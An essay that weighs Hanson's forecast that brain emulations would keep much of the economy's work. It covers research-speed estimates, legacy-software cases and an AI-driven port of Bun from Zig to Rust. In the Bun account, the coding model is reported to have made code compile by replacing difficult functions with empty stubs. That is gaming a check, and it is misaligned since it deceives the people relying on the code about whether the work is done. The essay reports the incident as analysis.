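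It seems reasonable to assume that research speed grows with the number of researchers raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.75. A millionfold increase in researchers would then finish 100 years of work in somewhere between about a day and five months. But these estimates come from much smaller increases, and the pattern might change over such a large range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which research speed grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 50,000 researchers to 50 billion would then make research only 2.3 times as fast, and the 100 years of work would take 44 years.

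### Copies, speed and experiments

These estimates describe what happens when more people work on a problem. An emulation project could also run the same people faster, which avoids much of the duplicated work.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) shows the cost of parallel work on a small scale. Language models ran automated laboratories that each wrote 40 papers. Three laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one working alone, but they cost about $280 instead of $92, partly because they repeated experiments before seeing one another's results. Emulations copied from a single researcher might repeat one another even more, since they would tend to have the same ideas, but they might also find it easier to divide up the work.

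A researcher who runs faster doesn't have this problem, because each thought can build on the last. Suppose the millionfold increase consists of 1,000 times as many researchers running 1,000 times as fast. If the power of 0.4 applies only to the extra researchers, and the extra speed counts in full, the 100 years shrink to a little over two days instead of five months.

But building an AI takes experiments as well as thought. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a week-long training run would feel like 19 years. Salamon notes that emulations would speed up along with computers, so computers would no longer seem to them to get faster. She counts this as a safety advantage, but it also means that fast researchers would spend much of their time waiting. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed named the running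 time of experiments as the main limit on how far their field could accelerate. If 5% of the 100 years consists of experiments that can't run any faster, the work would take at least five years, however many emulations joined it.

Experiments also compete with emulations for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that existing estimates of the returns to AI research come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to research effort may have come from the added computing power. If so, adding researchers without adding computing power would help less than the estimates suggest.

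Emulations could partly overcome this. With years of subjective time between results, they could design smaller and more informative experiments. A fast-growing economy would also produce many more chips, although extra chips do not always make a single experiment finish sooner. It seems more plausible that building their replacements would take months to a few years than a few days, even if the workforce grows suddenly at the start.

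### What the argument needs

The argument works only if emulations are cheap and fast, and can learn well enough to do research. The first emulations may not meet any of these conditions. If an emulated researcher costs as much to run as a human researcher earns, firms gain little by copying her, and the research workforce grows only as hardware becomes cheaper. How fast an emulation can run at an affordable price also depends on hardware.

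*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that helps design better AI, says that the effect of greater AI capability on research effort is especially hard to measure. By comparison, it is fairly easy to predict what a faithful emulation of an experienced researcher could contribute, because the original's work shows roughly what the copy can do.

More research effort must also be able to produce designed AI. Hanson's view that most innovation happens outside formal research counts against this, but it fits farming or retailing better than recent AI, where a few companies' researchers and training runs have produced many of the largest gains. Those gains also suggest that much less than 100 years of work would remain by the time emulations arrived. If ten years remained, a millionfold increase in research effort would finish the work in under four months, even if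 progress grew only as the 0.25 power of effort, as long as experiments didn't slow it down. Some unknown obstacle could still stop a very large workforce, even though a working emulation would prove that software can think as well as a person.

Finally, the argument assumes that nobody stops the research. Emulations would have a reason to want a halt, since their jobs would be at stake, and Salamon allows for the possibility of one. But a halt would have to cover almost every firm and government with enough computers, because copies of one good, willing researcher could staff an entire laboratory.

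## The case that emulations would last

The arguments that emulations would come too late, or would soon build their own replacements, both assume that designed AI would beat emulations at almost every job soon after it became good at some of them. Hanson thinks this is unlikely. He expects emulations to lose some tasks early and keep others for a long time, much as wood stayed in use after steel was invented. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, posted on Overcoming Bias about three years after his book came out, he supports this view with a theory of how the software in brains differs from the software people write.

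### Why some old technologies survive

New technologies sometimes replace old ones almost completely. Hanson's examples include asphalt, which carries far more traffic than gravel, and new versions of Windows. Other old technologies keep a large share for a very long time. People still walk despite cars and trains, builders still use wood, and sales of paper books were growing when Hanson wrote, even though e-books were popular.

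Hanson explains the difference by comparing the new technology's average advantage with how much that advantage varies across uses. Steel is far better than wood for a skyscraper but no better for a garden shed, so people still build wooden sheds. The old technology lasts longer when the uses are more varied and when the designs on each side are more varied. As an extreme case, he imagines a contest between all technologies whose names start with A and all those whose names start with G. Neither group is likely to drive out the other, because the members of each have so little in common.

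Hanson gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Suppose that designed AI's cost advantage over emulations varies from task to task along a bell curve. Then

share of tasks that emulations keep = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

where *m* is the average advantage, *s* is the spread around it (one standard deviation), and Φ gives the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Both *m* and *s* are logarithms of cost ratios, so a tenfold spread means that for about two-thirds of tasks the advantage is within a factor of ten of the average.

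| Designed AI's average cost advantage | Share left to emulations, tenfold spread | Share left to emulations, twofold spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times | 32% | 6% |
| 10 times | 16% | 0.05% |
| 100 times | 2% | almost none |

If the spread is wide, designed AI has to become about a hundred times cheaper on average before emulations lose nearly everything, whereas a threefold cost advantage is almost enough if the spread is narrow. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of the spread, which nobody has measured for mental work.

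Hanson's examples don't settle the question, because he hand-picked them and some of the old technologies survived for reasons that wouldn't help emulations. Walking needs no equipment, and some people like paper books. Horses did many kinds of work on farms, on roads and in mines, but engines replaced them in nearly all of it within a few decades. Varied uses protect an old technology only until the new one's average advantage is large enough.

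### Hardware and the return of lost jobs

Hanson thinks the spread must be very wide for mental work, because such work ranges from bookkeeping to raising money for a start-up, people differ a lot in their abilities, and computer systems differ even more. He compares it with physical work, where machines have been replacing people fairly steadily for centuries. People still do many physical tasks by hand, and no single general machine ever took over all physical work at once.

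He accepts that computers have one advantage that applies almost everywhere, because chips keep improving and biological brains hardly do. This could outweigh all the variety in software, and humans might then lose most of their jobs quickly. In the formula, cheaper hardware raises *m* and leaves *s* unchanged. If the two kinds of software were equally good on average but chips made designed AI a hundred times cheaper than people, humans would keep only 2% of tasks, even with a tenfold spread.

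Emulation would put brain software on the same chips. In this example, its share would go back up to 50%, which is why Hanson predicts that emulations would take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost to computers, then slowly lose them again as designed software improved. The spread doesn't affect the recovery itself, only how long it lasts. With a twofold spread, emulations would be almost out of work again once designed AI became a few times cheaper.

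The prediction makes most sense for jobs that people lost because their wages were too high. Suppose a firm replaced a translator who charged $40 an hour with software that did the same work for $5. If an emulated translator cost $2 an hour, the firm might well switch back, unless it had already rebuilt its business around the software. But emulated clerks would not regain work like long division, because a spreadsheet can do millions of sums for less than a cent.

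The argument also has a gap, because a program built for one task may need far fewer chips than a whole brain, even if both can use the same kind. Emulations would then be at a disadvantage in almost every job, just as humans are now because of their slow biological hardware. Whether emulations would take back many jobs therefore depends heavily on what they cost to run.

### Hanson's 80% estimate

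In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% whether or not they did. In the later post he raised the 5% figure to 80% and offered to bet at even odds, which would favor him if his new estimate were right.

The 80% is his probability that the book will be a useful guide to a real period. That requires more than emulations earning some minimum share of world income, because the book's description of their society must also be roughly right. His proposed bet, however, starts only when an emulation costs no more than the median human worker. If nobody ever builds one that cheap, the bet never starts, so it can't really test an unconditional forecast.

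Commenters on Overcoming Bias tried to make the terms precise. Hanson suggested a limit of fewer than ten economic doublings. Ten doublings would take 150 to 200 years at today's rate of one every 15 to 20 years. One reader expected AI to produce huge growth before emulations appeared, and worried that ten further doublings could then take a long time. That reader proposed ten doublings or ten years, whichever was shorter. Another reader offered to bet that the total pay of emulations would always stay below 10% of GDP.

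A third reader asked what had happened in three years to move Hanson from 5% to 80%. Hanson replied that the reader should take him at his word about the theoretical arguments in the post. The old figures were minimums, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but it is still very large for an argument that added no new data. The variety argument is a decent reason to raise the probability that emulations would find work if someone built them, but it doesn't bear on whether anyone will, so 80% seems hard to justify as an unconditional estimate.

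### How brain software differs from written software

The other theoretical argument concerns the quality of the software. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson uses "code" for both computer programs and the brain structures that produce thought. He had met people who found it obvious that brain code could never compete, but they rarely explained why, and he found very little written on the question.

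His theory uses two ideas from programming. Abstraction means replacing many similar routines with one general routine. Modularity means limiting the dependencies between parts, so that changing one part forces few changes elsewhere.

Programmers rely mostly on modularity. Someone who needs a new function usually writes it in a new file, with as few links to the rest of the system as possible. Memory is cheap, so it hardly matters if the new code repeats some of the old. Programmers also look for better ways to organise the whole system, but they put limited effort into this because software becomes harder to change as it ages, and they expect to rewrite it before long.

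Evolution could not start from scratch. Brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, and brains never separated software from hardware. A new ability therefore required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more compact way of representing what the brain already knew. Hanson thinks that constant pressure for compactness over a very long time produced code that is very well integrated and abstract but not very modular.

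This would explain why brains cope well with local damage, why nobody can easily cut out a piece of brain that does one useful job, and why one brain can learn both law and carpentry. But the same design is wasteful for simple work. People work through a general problem one step at a time, and Hanson says the whole brain contributes to each step. A computer can carry out a simple sequence of steps with a tiny fraction of that machinery.

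The theory is plausible, but other accounts could explain the same facts, so Hanson suggests testing it on code written by compilers and similar tools. He calls this code "code-cubed", because evolution wrote the brain, brains wrote the tools, and the tools wrote the code. If poorly integrated writers produce poorly integrated code, code-cubed should be even more modular than human-written code, less well organised and quicker to rot. He points out that programmers who change a program rerun the compiler instead of editing its old output. A reader added that programmers treat code generated from database layouts the same way.

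These examples are weak evidence because rerunning a compiler takes almost no effort, so programmers would do it even if the old output were very well organised. Software written by language models would be a much better test, since people keep and edit it.

### An airline run by both

Hanson concludes that artificial code should do narrow tasks that change quickly and need few connections to other tasks, while brain code should do broad, stable tasks that require a lot of context. Since organisations usually put the narrow work at the bottom and the broad work at the top, he expects that "brains will manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details."

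Under Hanson's theory, an airline might divide its work between designed software and emulations. The software would set the price of each seat, calculate how much fuel each flight needs, and match bags to passengers. These tasks have clear goals, need fast answers, and change whenever fares or fuel prices change. Airlines already use computers for most of them, and the theory implies that emulations are unlikely to take them over.

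At an airline, emulations would decide which cities to serve, whether to order aircraft that will fly for 25 years, and how to settle a dispute with the pilots' union. Each decision affects finance, maintenance, staff and reputation. The considerations change slowly, and reaching a good decision can take weeks.

Some junior jobs are also what Hanson calls "tangled", meaning heavily connected to other work. When a storm closes an airport, a duty manager has to find legal working hours for the crews, hotel rooms for passengers and repair slots for the aircraft, while talking to people who are changing their own plans. Hanson would expect an emulation to do this job well. It would be even harder to replace if the crew planners and maintenance chiefs were emulations too, since he thinks each kind of code works more easily with its own kind.

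But his criteria can conflict. The duty manager's work is tangled, which favours an emulation, but it also changes by the minute and involves fast, precise communication with many people and systems, which favours artificial code. The theory gives no way to weigh these against each other. The share of the payroll that goes to tangled work also matters, because a long era of emulations needs many jobs like the duty manager's. If emulations kept only the top of the organisation, they might hold a small fraction of the jobs, though a larger fraction of the pay.

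### Where language models fit

When Hanson wrote about brain code, he could reasonably treat artificial code as something programmers typed. He mentioned in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets produced "a few parts" of it. Code produced this way has since become the most important kind of AI, and it resembles his description of a brain in several ways.

Training adjusts a language model's billions of numbers together instead of storing its knowledge in separate modules, and engineers can't easily pull out the numbers that hold its knowledge of contract law. The count of these numbers is fixed before training begins, so a model that has to predict a vast amount of text must find compact representations that serve many subjects at once. Hanson thinks a very similar pressure made brains abstract. If his account of evolution is right, it gives some reason to expect well-integrated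 code from training too.

Hanson could reply that evolution had far longer to search. He argued in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that artificial software would need unrealistically large investments to match brains at what brains do best. But AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so investments that seemed unrealistic then may now be realistic.

Hanson's own experience with language models gives him a better reply. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview he gave ten years after his book, he describes pointing out to a model that two of its beliefs conflict. The model agrees and can often accept a resolution, but the next person who asks gets the old answer because the conversation hasn't changed the model. He thinks language models have learned the basics of most fields without integrating them. A human expert who accepts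 a correction usually carries it into later work, and so would an emulation that can form new memories. This gives emulations an advantage in tangled jobs, but it may not last, since Hanson hopes that models will learn this kind of integration over the coming decades.

The evidence from real work is mixed. In a conversation that Yascha Mounk published, one speaker says AI already does diagnosis, writing, research and routine tasks "perfectly", and calls its coding spectacular. This is surely too strong, but the list covers far more than narrow, low-level tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a podcast episode, reports that models still struggle with complex tasks in the real world. It describes attempts to measure this gap, including simulated vending machine businesses and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government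 paperwork. Running a café is tangled in Hanson's sense, so the models seem to be weak roughly where his theory predicts. The episode calls the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. The gap could reflect a lasting difference in how the two kinds of software are organised, or just a lack of training on that kind of work.

### One inventor or one kind of system

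Hanson acknowledges that his argument would fail if one research team found a few key insights and quickly built a system that did almost all mental work better than anything else. Artificial software could then displace emulations in most jobs at once. He thinks only a small minority of people should spend time on this scenario, because advances in computer science have not been much more sudden or concentrated than advances in other fields, and such an invention would be far bigger than any in recent history.

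This argument rests on the view that intelligence is mostly a collection of separate abilities. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson suggests that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. On this view, there is no central trick to discover, and AI has to improve one ability at a time.

So far, Hanson has mostly been right that no single team would leave everyone else behind. In the Info-Tech interview he points to strong Chinese models that anyone can download, and he expects competition to push prices down towards costs, so that investors in the leading American companies lose their money. Progress has also looked fairly continuous. An earlier 80,000 Hours episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, concluded that AI had been getting "a bit more useful every month for years now", although an update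 notes that many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, argues that AI's effects will be gradual, but makes an exception for a break such as AI that improves itself.

But emulations could lose their jobs even if all of this is right. A commenter on Hanson's post told him that emulations would have to compete with ordinary progress in machine intelligence, and that people who fear one brilliant machine in a basement were not his real opponents. That criticism has held up well. An emulated lawyer's prospects depend on whether one kind of system can do most kinds of work, much more than on how many companies sell it.

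General-purpose models make this more likely. The same model can draft a contract, debug a program and summarise medical research, and a better training method tends to improve all three. In the formula, each improvement raises designed AI's average advantage in many tasks at once, as cheaper chips did. The spread may also shrink if one system replaces thousands of specialised programs with different strengths. Hanson himself observed that technologies that win completely tend to come from one or a few key innovations and to have "some simple essential commonality". Language models fit that description better than earlier software did, because they share a basic design and training method.

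This weakens Hanson's inference from "no single team will invent AI" to "plenty of work will remain for emulations", which he treats as fairly direct. It doesn't show that designed AI will take over all at once, because models remain much better at some tasks than at others, and firms take time to adopt them.

### What Hanson expects from language models

Hanson has remained sceptical as language models have improved. In an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he compared emulations with language models and discussed full human-level AI as something for the next 60 to 90 years. He also argued that chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of AI's economic performance, and that automation has grown steadily even while computing power grew exponentially. In Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below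 1%. That estimate does not cover whether AI will quickly take most jobs.

His most detailed forecast is in the Info-Tech interview. He says that excitement about AI has surged about every 30 years for over a century, and that each time some people thought machines were about to take over everything. He doesn't think the present surge is the last. He expects spending on software to triple, with 20% of it going to AI companies and that share making up about half of their revenue. On these figures, AI companies would eventually earn slightly more than the whole software industry does today.

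That would be an enormous business, at least as important to the economy as the internet. But Hanson thinks the world needs innovations of that size just to keep doubling its output every 20 years or so. He expects the models to do best where people can state the rules precisely, as in programming and mathematics, and he thinks most ordinary jobs are safe for now. Fame's *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) quotes him predicting that even programmers could earn more, because demand for software is "almost limitless". He allows that somebody may find a way to make current AI much more widely useful, but he bets that nobody will.

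This fits his division of labour and is also a forecast that events could fairly soon prove wrong. If current models or their close successors begin to run cafés and manage storms at airports reliably, that will be strong evidence against his claim that tangled work belongs to brains. The claim will look much stronger if they don't progress beyond well-defined tasks.

In 2026 Hanson spoke about *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, and he told Info-Tech that there is still a "substantial chance" that emulation will be the first human-level AI. But he now fears it will come later than he had hoped, because he expects shrinking populations and a failing culture to slow innovation. He also says another AI boom in about 30 years might fully replace human workers. That would be in the mid-2050s, soon after Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation but well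 before Schons's later dates.

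## What the history of legacy software shows

Emulations might keep their jobs even where designed AI was better, because they were there first. Programmers call a program legacy software when it stays in use because replacing it and everything built around it would cost more than keeping it. An emulated mind would resemble such a program. It would work, nobody would fully understand it, and people have spent thousands of years building languages, firms and laws around minds of that kind.

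### The Microsoft engineer of 1990

In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines an older software engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016 as much as possible. Her designs fit Microsoft's systems, so she should hope those systems stay dominant. If other companies' systems take over, their engineers will redesign more things from scratch and discard her choices. A young engineer with the same ambition should hope other systems do take over, because he can move to them early and shape them.

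Hanson sees human minds and ordinary software as two competing systems of this kind. If software displaces human workers directly, its designers will copy whatever they understand about brains, which may not be much. By the time they understand more, they may have invested too heavily in other approaches to change course. If cheap emulations came first, designers would rely more on them and less on ordinary software, so trade, war and politics would stay suited to human minds for longer. Emulations would also learn to take brain software apart, and later software would inherit more from it.

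The post is mainly about influence, which can outlast a job. The engineer's designs might still shape software in 2016, long after Microsoft stopped paying her. Similarly, later software could inherit features of human minds even after emulations stopped earning wages. Emulations would stay competitive only if employers found it cheaper to keep using the emulations themselves.

Employers could have two reasons to keep using brain emulations once designed AI exists. Suppose a firm wants to replace its payroll program. It has to pay for a new one that handles every odd case the old one does (the rewriting cost). It may also have to pay to change the tax forms, bank files and staff routines that depend on the old program (the refitting cost). A high rewriting cost gives the firm a reason to keep the old program. A high refitting cost does so only if the new program behaves differently, because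 the existing forms, files and routines will still work with a replacement that accepts the same inputs and produces the same outputs.

### Government systems that outlived their replacements

Governments and banks still depend on programs written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditor, scored 69 federal systems and listed the 11 most in need of modernisation. They were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. The two Treasury systems on the list, aged 59 and 51, run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain. The oldest system was still running after 60 years, in which the economy doubles about four times at today's growth rate.

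Agencies have tried to replace such systems, but by February 2025 they had finished three of the ten urgent cases GAO named in 2019. GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023) put the cost of running all ten at about $337 million a year, or roughly $34 million each. That is little for systems on which whole agencies depend, so managers have a good reason to put off a replacement that might fail.

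Replacing legacy software can go badly. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system, and it abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. For the fourth, it chose a commercial product in 2017 and installed it at five medical centres, but halted the rollout in April 2023 after complaints from veterans and clinicians. It added one more site in 2024 and then announced that it would resume. GAO found in 2025 that users at the original five sites were still generally dissatisfied.

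The early failures seem to have come mostly from rewriting costs. Refitting probably mattered more in the fourth attempt, since the department was buying finished software but clinicians still had to work with it. The IRS has a similar problem with taxpayer records. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* quotes GAO as saying that many of the agency's processes depend, directly or indirectly, on the output of one system written in COBOL and assembly code. A replacement would have to reproduce that output, or the IRS would have to change all those processes.

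These cases support the view that a working system can survive for decades after better technology exists. But they come from public agencies, which are rarely shut down because their software is inefficient. Hanson's emulations would work in very competitive markets, where a firm that kept an expensive old system might not survive long.

### What happened to programs that ran on an emulator

Old software also needs hardware that can run it. In 2006, Apple began selling Macs with Intel chips, which could not directly run programs built for the PowerPC chips in earlier Macs. It supplied Rosetta, which translated the old programs' instructions as they ran. Users could keep their programs without waiting for anybody to rewrite them, although many ran more slowly.

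Rosetta kept these programs running for about five years. Apple left it out of the operating system it released in 2011, by which time most developers had produced Intel versions. Abandoned programs stopped working on up-to-date Macs. This is probably the closest software parallel to brain emulation, and it is not very encouraging for emulations. Rosetta let old programs run on new hardware, but they still lost to faster ones that did the same work, and Apple, which controlled the platform, eventually dropped support.

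Most of those developers had the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and could convert it for the new chips. A designer of AI would lack that advantage. In a mailing list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to tangled financial software that survives only as object code, the version that the machine runs. He says a programmer given dozens of such programs would find it very hard to extract a general one that could do the same work.

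Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson's opponent, replied that brains organise themselves from a small number of principles, so engineers would need to learn only those. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether the number is small, or how many other details a brain needs. Language models give Smigrodzki's view some support, because fairly compact training methods have produced systems with very broad abilities. This suggests that engineers may not need to decipher the brain to replace much of what it does, though it doesn't show that brains develop in a similar way.

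### Porting Bun in 11 days

Until recently, programmers had good reason to avoid rewriting a large program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a team might expect a rewrite to take nine months and then spend 18 or more on it. Other programmers keep adding features to the old program in the meantime, and the team has to copy those too.

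*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much faster rewrite. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig in April 2021. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and a long list of memory bugs. Rust, another language, detects many such bugs before a program runs. Sumner estimates that moving Bun to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and says he would never have done it.

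Instead he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, running about 64 copies at once at the peak. He first worked out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. One copy then translated each file while two others looked for errors. The translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies divided these among themselves, then worked through the failing tests. At one point the model made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and Sumner had to change its instructions. The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

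The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. Sumner also lists 128 old bugs that the new version corrects. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has an interest in the rewrite looking successful. But some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, got Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to report that it was running the new version of Bun, which Bun's developers had not yet put into a regular release.

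Bun's Zig version lasted about five years and was replaced once rewriting software became much cheaper. Refitting took almost no work because the port kept Bun's behaviour, and Sumner says that when Claude Code switched over, "barely anyone noticed". Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not. If that holds more widely, legacy software will be a much weaker reason to expect old systems to last.

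### Replacing a program that has no tests

Sumner could merge a million lines of new code because he had a reliable way to check them. On Linux, Bun's tests make about 1.39 million checks, each comparing what the program does with what it should do. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the team could run them on both the Zig and Rust versions.

*COBOL-Coder* (2026) measured how well several models translate COBOL into Java on benchmark tasks. Two versions of the paper's own specialised model produced a correct program on the first attempt 81% and 84% of the time, and a larger general model managed almost 90%. About 98% of the translations compiled, so between 9% and 17% of them ran but did the wrong thing. An agency could not safely switch its payments to such a translation without a way to find those errors, which COBOL systems often lack.

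Finding errors in translated code is difficult enough that IBM has built a separate system for it. The system, described in *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025), combines automatic checks with language models that judge the code. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) takes the old program's behaviour as the standard, because documents and test data are often missing. Software generates complete test cases, and the new program has to match the old one's behaviour on them. The method this work builds on had handled 4,114 lines of COBOL, less than a hundredth of the size of Bun. These results are promising but come from small programs and benchmarks, and they don't show that AI can replace a live government system.

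A brain is harder to check than either kind of program. Nobody has a list of correct responses to everything an airline's duty manager might face, and many of her decisions have no single correct response. If an airline replaced her with designed AI, it might discover only during a storm that she used to phone a particular hotel before its rooms ran out. Much of what makes experienced workers valuable is never written down, which strengthens Hanson's argument.

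Emulation would partly remove this protection. Nobody can return a human manager to the same state and ask her the same question a thousand times, but an employer could do that with an emulation of her. The employer could restore the emulation to the same saved state before each test, vary the details of a storm, and record what she did. The records would serve as a test suite for designed AI, or as training data for a distilled copy. They would still miss rare situations, as the COBOL tests might, but an emulated worker would be much easier to replace than the human she came from.

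Employers also don't need an exact replacement. When a manager retires, the airline hires somebody who will do the job differently and accepts some mistakes while the new manager learns. Designed AI would only have to do the job well enough for its price, so the lack of a test suite protects emulations less from ordinary competition than from exact copying.

### Does code written by code rot faster?

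Programs also become harder to change usefully as people adapt them, a problem programmers call software rot. Hanson says this is why most code in use is not an edited version of the first program that did the job. He thinks brains rot too, since people become less flexible with age, but he sees little sign of rot in the evolved systems that people use to learn.

Programmers now merge large amounts of code from AI agents, so researchers can begin to test his prediction that code written by other code is less well organised than human-written code and rots faster.

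The worry that AI-assisted code is short-lived came partly from GitClear, a company that analyses software development. It examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that programmers were reverting or updating a growing share of lines within two weeks of writing them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested this in *Will It Survive?* (2026) by following 648,959 lines that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. Agent code did not change sooner than human code in the same projects. When every batch of changes counted equally, programmers modified agent lines at a rate about 17% lower than human lines, mainly because of code from Copilot and Codex, which work under human supervision. There was no significant difference when every line counted equally.

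Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied 182 projects over 13 months and also found similar overall rates of change. But agent code needed 46% more corrective work, such as bug fixes. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the project needed more corrective work in the next. Projects that merged more code without review also had more trouble, so some of the difference may come from careless supervision. Xia and Miller also describe an earlier study of 807 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but the code became persistently more complex and this eventually slowed the projects down, which is quite close to what Hanson means by rot.

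How researchers measure code survival and corrective work makes a large difference to the results. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed their data in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents still tended to last longer than human code, but the results for Devin, a more autonomous agent, varied with the method. When they tried Xia and Miller's approach on their own projects, the extra corrective work depended on how they sorted changes into bug fixes and other kinds. Xia and Miller had checked their own sorting against 100 changes that one of them labelled by hand, and it matched those labels very well.

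The findings on bug fixes and complexity therefore give Hanson's prediction some support, but those on how soon programmers replace the code do not. The studies cover little more than a year, and rot can take many years to become serious. They also provide little evidence about duplication, which would be a more direct sign of poor organisation. Sumner did run extra passes to remove duplicated code from the new Bun, but one project is weak evidence, especially since he had told the model to keep the old program's structure.

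Even if Hanson is right about rot, that may not help emulations much. Rot is a serious problem when a rewrite takes a year, but a firm that can rewrite a program in 11 days can let it rot and then replace it. Programmers already regenerate compiled code instead of maintaining it. Slow rot would remain an advantage for brains mainly in work where frequent replacement is risky or hard to check.

### What horses left behind

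A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked Hanson what lasting influence horses had on transport that it would lack if people had gone straight from walking to cars. If horses left little trace, emulations might too, since they would also be an intermediate technology. Hanson replied that horses need much the same things as humans, so people changed little to accommodate them. On this view, human minds are different because people have built nearly everything in the economy around them.

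That is a reasonable answer about influence, but it gives little reason to expect emulations' wages to hold up. People built stables, carriages and a fodder trade around horses, but roads fitted to horses protected their jobs only until something else could use the roads. Cars then took over the roads, and most of the rest disappeared along with the horses' jobs.

Designed AI may similarly be able to use much of what people have built around human minds. Language models already read contracts, answer email and use software made for people, because they learned from human writing. An airline could give designed AI the duty manager's telephone, timetable and instructions without rebuilding its operations. The cost of refitting would then keep the airline running in the human way, but it wouldn't protect the emulation's job. Designed AI would find it harder to satisfy laws that require a human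 decision-maker, and emulations might have an advantage there.

Refitting costs could even put emulations that arrived late at a disadvantage. Hanson himself observes that software sometimes replaces humans at a task but that "the reverse almost never happens". Once firms had adapted their records, procedures and training to designed AI, an emulation would have to be cheap enough for the savings to cover the cost of changing them back.

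## Whether emulated brains could be edited and improved

Designed AI keeps getting better, so an emulation that stayed as it was scanned would eventually lose almost any job. Emulations could keep up only if somebody found ways to improve them. People could run an emulation without understanding it, which Hanson presented to Horgan as an advantage, like that of running old software on an emulator. The usual objection to improving emulations is that this lack of understanding would probably make them hard to redesign, just as a programmer struggles to redesign a program without knowing how it works.

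Hanson accepts most of this. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond "a limited set of tweaks". How realistic this is depends on how much people must learn about the brain to build the first emulation. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to another chapter of Bostrom's book, contrasts two views. In a 2008 analysis, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described copying the brain's low-level workings without much understanding of how it computes. Kenneth Hayworth expects the first emulation to make heavy use of advanced cognitive neuroscience. If Hayworth is right, the emulation's builders would already understand much of what they might want to edit, but AI designers could use the same knowledge.

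### Choosing whom to copy, and when

The safest improvements don't require editing the brain. A firm could scan unusually able people, train many copies of each in different ways, and then copy whichever performed best. If training results follow a bell curve and each standard deviation adds 10% to output, the best of 100 trained copies would produce about 25% more than the average copy, the best of 10,000 about 39% more, and the best of a million about 49% more. The first hundred copies would provide about half the gain of a million, so the benefits of selection alone would soon diminish.

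In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that firms would choose robot-like people to emulate, which would remove most of the difference between emulations and other AI. He may be right about routine work, where patience and accuracy matter most. But on Hanson's theory, brains do best at tangled jobs, such as running an airline during a storm, and robot-like people seem a poor choice for those.

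Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects ems to become mentally inflexible with age until they can no longer earn enough to support themselves. Faster ems would reach that point sooner, since a 40-year career at 1,000 times human speed lasts about two weeks of calendar time. A firm would therefore want to save a copy of a worker at her peak and start new copies from it.

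*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes an emulated worker saved at a moment when it is eager to begin work. The worker remembers years of training, a restful holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech. The employer runs a copy for a limited period and then restarts from the saved state. These resets also make it harder for workers to plot against the employer.

How much an emulation loses by being reset depends on the job. An emulated proofreader might lose little by forgetting each day's work. But an airline's duty manager who started every morning from the same saved state would not remember what went wrong in last week's storm. She would have to read notes about it, much as a language model does, and would lose one of the main advantages emulations seem to have in tangled work. The airline could let one copy keep learning and save a new starting point from her every few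 months, but that copy would also age.

### Adjusting settings as drugs do

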